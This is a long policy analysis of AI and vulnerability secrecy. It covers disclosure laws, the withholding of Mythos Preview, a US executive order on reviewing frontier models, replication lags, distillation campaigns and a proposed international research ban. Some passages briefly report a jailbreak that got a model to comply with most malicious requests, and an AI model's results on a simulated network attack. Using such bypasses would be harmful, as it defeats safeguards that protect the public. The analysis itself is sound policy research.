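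The split that Bilge and Dumitras found was still visible in 2025. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches arrived in late July, and that three more did so afterwards. One group used the flaws to install ransomware. Secrecy could not have stopped the groups that already knew about the flaws, but the others may have depended on the disclosure or the patch.

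### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that make or supply network products, including software, to report security flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules only encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the state. However, the rules forbid researchers from publishing a flaw before its patch is released unless they consult the authorities, from releasing programs made to exploit it, and from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

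The rule stops law-abiding researchers from informing foreign attackers, but it may also give their findings to a very capable attacker at home. If the ministry shares its reports with Chinese intelligence, government hackers learn of flaws before most defenders do. The hackers would have to use the flaws quickly, because the vendor also knows and can start on a patch, but they would still have the weeks or months before users install it.

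Some evidence suggests that this happens. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state groups had used more zero-day flaws over the previous year, probably because of the new rule. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports from its database with other organisations, some with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The government has also shown that it expects prompt reports. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the severe Log4Shell flaw in November 2021 and told the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry learned of it about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

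But neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council traced a particular attack to a particular report. Google attributed the use of seven zero-day flaws to Chinese government-backed groups in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024, so the number did not rise steadily. Those counts include only attacks that someone detected and attributed, so they can't establish whether the rule led to more attacks. Chinese state groups also used zero-day flaws before 2021, so some of the attacks since then would have happened without the rule.

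The SharePoint attacks raised a related worry that flaws shared with defenders could leak to attackers. Microsoft gives some security companies details shortly before it releases patches, and several of those companies were Chinese. The first attacks came at about the time Microsoft sent out details, and Microsoft investigated whether a recipient had leaked them. It did not announce finding a leak, but in August 2025 it stopped giving exploit code in advance to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies' customers now wait longer for protection, even if nobody leaked anything.

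Any government that collects unpatched flaws creates a target for thieves. The NSA lost control of the exploit code later used in WannaCry, even though it had strong reason to guard it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. A capable attacker would gain less by stealing these reports, since at least one attacker already has each flaw.

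### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing to give access to "a limited group of critical industry partners and open source developers" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*), so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

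Anthropic also delayed publishing details of most of the flaws, because more than 99 per cent had no patch when it announced the findings. It described only some of the patched ones. For a number of others it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a written description. A hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can use the hash to check that the company had written it by April.

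Delaying the details of a flaw affects people who would have read them. How many attackers would have found the flaw anyway depends on how often different people discover the same one. In 2017 RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year. The same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent, using flaws reported to vendors.

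At those rates, someone else would find between 57 and 200 of 1,000 unpatched flaws within a year. Publishing all 1,000 at once would therefore give attackers between 800 and 943 flaws that outsiders would not have found in that time. Both estimates come from a period when people did most of the searching. Widely available AI models would raise the rate, and two groups running similar models on the same code may be especially likely to find the same flaws.

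Withholding Anthropic's Mythos Preview is harder to defend if other models can do the same work. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, gave small open-weight models code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had described, and they recovered much of the same analysis. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant pieces of code, and recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than searching whole programs, as Mythos Preview had to do. AISLE also had a commercial reason to play down Anthropic's lead. The test is good evidence that an attacker who knew where to look could have used a cheaper model, but weak evidence that he could have used one to find thousands of flaws.

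Keeping the model private also could not help for long. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards in June, about two months after announcing Project Glasswing. Defenders had even less time to themselves if rival or open models caught up sooner. Two months would be enough to write many patches, but probably not enough for volunteer maintainers to repair thousands of flaws, because they first have to confirm that each report is real.

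Attackers can also use each patch from the project to find the flaw it fixes. Large companies with automatic updates gain the most, while a hospital running old equipment may be more exposed after the patch than before it, because nobody had previously noticed the flaw. The hospital would have been safer if its supplier had received the details early enough to update the equipment. Commey's warning about defenders with few resources therefore applies most strongly to organisations outside the partner group.

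Withholding Mythos Preview is easier to justify as a defense against amateurs and small criminal groups than against states, which have other ways to get such a model and may already know about some of the flaws. A public version without safeguards would have let an amateur both find the flaws and exploit them. No one has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented.

### Executive Order 14409

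The announcement of Mythos Preview also changed American policy. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which deals with software flaws and findings about AI models' capabilities.

For software flaws, it told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches to distribute first. Participation is voluntary, and the arrangement is a larger version of coordinated disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that pooling this information in federal systems could attract attackers, and that it is unclear how the government will pay for the work.

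For AI models, the order created a voluntary review that works in four steps:

- Agencies develop classified benchmarks, or tests, of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
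- The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for developing, publishing or releasing a model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and another would have made it compulsory. Frazier, a legal scholar who had called for a similar period of testing, described the final version as "conspicuously hands-off".

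A developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule, so the order formally applies only to willing companies. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that refusing may make it harder for a company to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent an export letter that forced Anthropic to shut down two models. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July to launch it broadly.

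The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank has long criticised the administration, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company changed its planned open launch because the government asked. This pressure works on American companies with contracts and reputations to protect. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that companies join to stay in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. The framework also does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

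### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August 2026 and kept it confidential. It showed the text to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that most developers of open-source models did not see it in advance. A small developer therefore cannot easily tell whether the rules will apply to its next model.

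Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman chose to mention it. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration reached an agreement with the non-profit in September but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign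 governments.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmarks secret, because they may contain real attack methods and a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it. This argument does not apply to the rest of the framework, since an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning how long a review lasts, who may appeal a decision or which companies took part.

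### The halt to public assessments

The government also stopped publishing much of what it learned about models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had published reports on the models it tested. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to halt those reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models privately. OpenAI, whose models it tests, lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers.

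By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had still not resumed publishing its research. It had no permanent director, and former officials said its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared officials could alter or suppress its findings to please AI companies, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

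In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models CAISI tested. A company choosing a model for customer service could use that result without running its own tests. A criminal could use it to find a compliant model, but could also find one in an afternoon by trying several, since anyone can download DeepSeek's weights.

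Outside testing in other countries also became harder. In April the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its tests of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. The results gave outsiders some independent support for Anthropic's claims and a sense of their limits. In September the institute did not get early access to a later model, Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House then asked both companies not to share further new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the change was recent and did not cover every model.

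### Laws that require disclosure

Some governments instead require developers to disclose what they know about their models' risks, but let them remove hazardous details. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to large companies that train the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

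| Rule | What the public sees | What the authorities receive | What developers may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Trade secrets, and details whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
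| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Similar material |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | In the summaries, commercially sensitive details and any that would weaken safeguards |

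California's law guards against excessive redaction. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This requirement resembles the public log proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, except that a false statement under the law can lead to a fine. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, so investors' and customers' reactions may matter more.

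Under all three schemes, a regulator can know more than the public does. For example, incident reports to Californian officials are exempt from the state's public records law. This protects details an attacker could use, but outsiders must rely on officials to notice when a company has played down an incident. The schemes also don't cover developers too small to qualify, and they have little force against foreign companies that do no business in the state or the EU. Meta refused to sign the European code, though the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

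These laws seem to reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, because a report can describe a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, how testers established it and what the developer did about it without including a working attack. They work less well when the sensitive information is simply that a model has a capability, because even a redacted report reveals that.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

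When findings stay private, outsiders cannot tell a real danger from a mistake or an excuse, as happened with the unpublished evidence behind the order against Fable 5. By contrast, independent experts had already discussed Anthropic's lattice papers in public when officials commented on recent discoveries in cryptography. The officials told AI companies that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and readers could compare that statement with the experts' analysis.

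Secrecy about test results also affects some readers more than others. Once a model is on sale, capable attackers and large banks can test it themselves, but small hospitals and local governments usually cannot and have to rely on what the developer says. Hiding a public model's results therefore hardly hinders determined attackers but deprives defenders with few resources of useful information. The case for secrecy is stronger before release, when a foreign intelligence service could learn from a report that a model is worth stealing, and for details that an attacker would need a long time to reproduce.

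Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported. Auditors can see material that would be dangerous to publish, so they can check a company without informing attackers. But they help the public only if they can report a serious problem over the company's objections. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought contract terms for outside evaluators that could prevent such reports. Companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, the Associated Press notes.

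## How long an unpublished AI finding stays exclusive

Withholding an AI finding keeps it from other people only until they get it another way. The replication lag is the time between one group achieving a result and another matching it. Anyone judging a publication control needs to know both how soon a second well-equipped laboratory will match the result and how soon the public will be able to download it. Amateurs have to wait until somebody publishes the result, because they gain nothing when a rival laboratory matches it in private.

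### Routes out of the laboratory

Researchers at rival companies read the same papers and work on the same problems, so they often reach the same results independently. They do so faster once they hear that an approach works.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Tom Brown, the first author of OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Trade-secret law forbids employees from taking documents, but they can still remember what worked. California, where the main American laboratories are, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure.

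Thieves can take documents, code or model weights. Someone who can only use a model through its developer's service can still collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The method | Skill, computing power and time |
| News that something works | A reason to try | The method, and everything above |
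| Staff who change employers | The method and the tacit knowledge | Computing power and data |
| Theft of documents or code | The method in detail | Skill and computing power |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Enough computing power to run it |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A model to train, and the chips to train it |

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, describes how others caught up. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and took 23 months. It gave the weights of its copy, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied for them. BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download,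 followed soon after.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 and had not managed it by late 2022. Its members were determined and could read OpenAI's paper, but the main obstacle to building such models was computing power, followed by engineering expertise. As far as Rethink Priorities could tell, every known model of this kind in the first two years after GPT-3 came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or a state body.

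Replication cost much less than the original work:

| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These cost estimates are rough, and the total for GPT-3 could plausibly be from $15 million to $130 million. If the estimates are right, the total fell about eightfold in two years, or nearly threefold a year. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta's engineers could also use published methods and free software for training large models.

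Running a finished model is far cheaper than training one. Rethink Priorities estimated that someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing, though setting it up would take a top computer science graduate about three months. A would-be propagandist with little money therefore gained much more from someone else releasing weights than from DeepMind catching up.

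Publication seems to have helped DeepMind and Google by showing them how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. They already had the chips, engineers and data. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper, or its earlier paper on how language models improve predictably with size, another group would have taken about six months to make either discovery, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. This estimate is based on one researcher's judgement.

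Publicity about what GPT-3 could do seems to have sped up its imitators more than sponsored computing power or free software did. Cutting technical details from the GPT-3 paper would therefore have done little to slow the most capable groups if OpenAI had still advertised the results.

OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for an estimated four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Rethink Priorities thinks both delays slowed the spread of such models significantly, but did not estimate by how much. Public announcements are an unreliable measure of how long a finding stays exclusive. Gopher existed for about a year before outsiders heard of it, and a state programme that matched a result might never announce it.

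### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and with more time to reason. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a comparable preview ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the announcement, it released a full model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. Alibaba and Google had also released early reasoning models by then, so at least three well-equipped companies had built such models without a published method to follow.

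Smaller groups followed once DeepSeek explained what it had done. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the central effect in a small model for about $30 of computing. Their model only solved number puzzles, which are much easier than the problems R1 could solve. But the timing suggests that OpenAI's secrecy had held back small groups more than its large competitors.

DeepSeek might have needed longer than the four months if it had worked alone. After R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such text on purpose. Ordinary answers from o1 would not have contained the hidden reasoning, which a competitor would most have wanted to copy.

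But OpenAI had probably had the idea for much longer than four months. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal project that seems to have been an early version of the work. If so, the finding stayed largely exclusive for about a year while OpenAI kept quiet, and competitors matched it within months of the announcement. OpenAI could hardly have sold the model without revealing that it worked.

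### What the present gap measures

In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Scher makes a similar guess about methods. He thinks that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked theirs, outsiders would have only what open developers know, "perhaps several months behind the frontier".

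Epoch AI and the institute measured gaps between finished models, so secrecy explains only part of those gaps. An open developer may know how to match a closed model and still lack the chips, especially if it is Chinese and subject to American export controls. Training also takes time, and the developer may then spend weeks testing the model or waiting for a good moment to release it.

Other factors make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and some copy the outputs of the models they are trying to match. Closed companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and a comparison of public releases leaves out that time. A competitor can match a model's scores by another method without ever learning the original one. The gap between models is therefore a poor guide to how long any particular finding stays secret, although it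 is a reasonable guide to how long amateurs must wait for a similar capability.

The wait also depends on someone continuing to release weights. If Chinese officials required licences for open models and refused to grant them, as the draft rules of October 2026 might allow, the public could wait much longer even if competing laboratories caught up just as fast.

### How much computing power rediscovery takes

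Secrecy about a method will not last if many groups can afford the experiments that would reveal it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had made use of in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He used the papers that introduced these improvements to estimate how much computing power each team had needed. Scher cites his estimate that eight H100 chips were enough to develop about half of them.

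A limit on total computing set at the amount used to train GPT-2, around 10²¹ operations, would also have ruled out only about half of them. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that, they would need:

10²¹ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or about three and a half days

Barnett counted only the experiments that teams reported, which leaves out most of their failures. If a team had used ten times as much compute on failed attempts as on the published ones, the same eight chips would still finish the work in about 40 days. Someone who has heard which idea worked can skip many of the failures.

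Some improvements need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a large model across many processors, took very little total computing, but its developers tested it on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A quarter of the improvements on the list used negligible total computing, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model.

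The estimate covers only methods that open developers adopted, so the secrets of closed laboratories may be harder to find. It also leaves out the later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1. Among improvements that needed substantial computing power, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett expects a typical finding in 2028 to involve around 1,000 H100s, which a small group could not easily buy or hide.

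Finding an idea can also take far fewer resources than learning how valuable it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of some innovations depends strongly on how much computing power a developer uses. Extrapolating from experiments, they argued that two such innovations could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was a better way of dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text.

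According to Barnett, the team that invented the transformer trained its models on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. A small group could therefore have made the discovery, but it could not have shown how much better transformers become at very large scale. GPT-3 showed this, and competitors responded. The most valuable finding for a laboratory to withhold may therefore be that a known idea keeps working when a model is a thousand times larger, which a small group can't check for itself but could learn from a one-sentence leak.

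A group without the chips would gain little from such a leak at first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only once its developer has enough computing power to use them. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. A state cut off from chips would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small models, and Barnett also thinks strict limits on computing could push researchers to do the same.

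### How the cost of reproduction falls

The amount of computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Barnett cites. If a result costs C to reproduce today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cost after t years is:

cost = C ÷ gᵗ

For a result that costs $10 million to reproduce now, a threefold and a faster, sixfold rate give these costs:

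| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $3.3 million | $1.7 million |
| 2 | $1.1 million | $280,000 |
| 3 | $370,000 | $46,000 |

Only governments, established AI companies and well-funded start-ups could realistically pay $10 million. A university group with a good grant could pay $370,000, and so could a criminal gang after a few successful extortions. Many individuals could raise $46,000. Cheaper chips would lower the costs further. If the amount of computing a dollar buys also grew 1.3-fold each year, the final cost in the threefold case would be about $170,000 instead of $370,000.

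Money can partly replace skill, so falling costs also allow less expert groups to replicate a result. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes, and about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models would be enough. If costs fell threefold a year for three years, the $10 million budget would fall to about $370,000 and the $2 million budget to about $74,000.

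The calculation probably overstates how fast small groups catch up. If most efficiency gains come from methods that pay off at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a small project gets less than the average improvement. Efficiency also improves partly because laboratories share what they learn. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secret methods could considerably slow smaller developers, but concludes that these developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remained shared. A laboratory that withholds a finding therefore delays its spread, and if the whole field withheld findings, costs would also fall more slowly.

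### Theft

Theft can end a finding's exclusivity early. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

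In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, staff used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans. The allegation has not been tested at trial. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say a foreign state was behind it.

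Most publicly known thefts are ones in which the thief was caught, so they cannot show how often theft succeeds. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. Without better security, withholding a finding can still keep it from people who are unable to steal it, but may do little to keep it from the states most willing to try.

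### Copying a model through its answers

Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic forbids competitors to distill its Claude models and does not offer Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

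By September it was reporting much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Operators it linked to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests on the busiest day, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to ThePrint. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare. These use the figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026):

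| Laboratory | Exchanges in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

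Three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. Nobody has published an independent count.

Even accurate counts would not show how much the copying helped. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory without its own way of training some ability can improve enormously by copying a leading model's answers, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. According to Liu, Anthropic says distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. An amateur with a few accounts could not copy Claude in the same way.

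Distillation makes secrecy about methods less effective, because a competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. But distillation requires access to the model, so a laboratory that wants to keep a dangerous capability exclusive has to restrict access as well as withhold the paper, and restricting access reduces its sales.

Developers can also make copying harder while still selling access. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company measured this itself, and the copiers have had little time to adapt. But if the figure holds, it is evidence that technical measures can hinder determined, well-funded organisations that had already ignored the terms of use.

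### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay of four to seven months is most valuable when defenders learn of the danger at the start and can deal with it before attackers catch up. Suppose a finding would let attackers cause h units of harm a month until defenders have a remedy. Defenders need F months to put one in place, and secrecy keeps the finding from attackers for D months. The harm before the remedy arrives is:

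harm = h × (F − D), or zero if D is at least F

With 10 units of harm a month and a four-month delay, the results depend heavily on how long the remedy takes:

| Time needed for a remedy | Harm without a delay | Harm with a delay | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 months | 60 | 20 | 67% |
| 24 months | 240 | 200 | 17% |

The calculation assumes that defenders start work when the delay begins. If they learn of the finding only when attackers do, a remedy that takes six months still leaves 60 units of harm, but four months later. The calculation also leaves out attackers whom secrecy doesn't hold back, such as a state that already has the finding and can use it throughout the delay.

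Companies can write many software patches within a few months. The researchers who found that AI-designed proteins could slip past DNA screening also had time to improve the screening software before they published. A new pathogen would be harder to prepare for. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. A Western regulator first authorised a vaccine about 11 months later, and vaccinating most people took much longer. The vaccine was developed exceptionally fast, but four months' warning would have covered only the early part of the work.

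Replacing encryption takes longer still. The United States aims to move federal systems to quantum-resistant methods by 2035. If someone found a practical attack on the new methods, a few months' secrecy would let officials stop installing them and start on an alternative, but it could not protect systems that already relied on them or messages that a foreign agency had already recorded.

Some harms, such as fraud with copied voices, have no technical remedy. Delaying a model's release still spares people the harm that would have happened during the delay, and it gives banks time to change how they confirm payments. But honest users also lose the model's benefits during that time, and their loss can easily be larger than the harm avoided if the misuse would have been minor.

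A lead can also give governments time to act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also want faster work on technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI. If automated AI research became dangerous enough, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making further automation safer. A company that instead spent its four months building a more powerful model would leave defenders facing a greater danger when the delay ended.

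## Research bans backed by inspection

Withholding a finding stops working once another group makes the same discovery and publishes it. A research ban would forbid that group from doing the research. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a detailed plan for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their plan.

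### What the agreement would forbid

Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted both the computing power used to train AI and research into better methods. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move it to a facility open to inspectors.

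The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on chips would fail without them. If the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must find shrinks at the same rate:

16 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 0.2 H100s after four years

An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. After four years of ordinary progress, inspectors would therefore have to monitor home computers. A single discovery could shorten that time without warning. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

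Article VIII of the agreement restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which scientists could do under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

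A related draft treaty accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article VIII uses "banned" instead of "prohibited" and restricts more, including all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

The drafters suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". They expect that making dangerous AI research socially unacceptable would reduce it, and they think there may be few enough top researchers for governments to keep track of many of them. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They would also offer researchers other work, following the model of the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet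 weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

### Three kinds of violator

In June 2026 Scher listed 28 mechanisms for checking that covert state programmes, established companies and rogue academics were obeying such a ban. He grouped the mechanisms by what they monitor, so matching them to violators takes some inference:

| Violator | Main difficulty | Most useful mechanisms | What could defeat them |
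|---|---|---|---|
| Covert state programme | Finding it | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence work, interviews, search warrants | A hidden data centre with a small, loyal staff |
| Established company | Telling banned work from permitted work | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of plans and papers | Work done away from monitored systems |
| Rogue academic | Finding the work before it is public | Monitoring of public research, outreach, tips from colleagues | A small private cluster and anonymous publication |

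Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best ways to find covert projects. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's whole family. Large projects have more people who might talk. If each of 500 staff independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 92 per cent. With 20 staff it would be 10 per cent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a security service that frightens one of them probably frightens them all.

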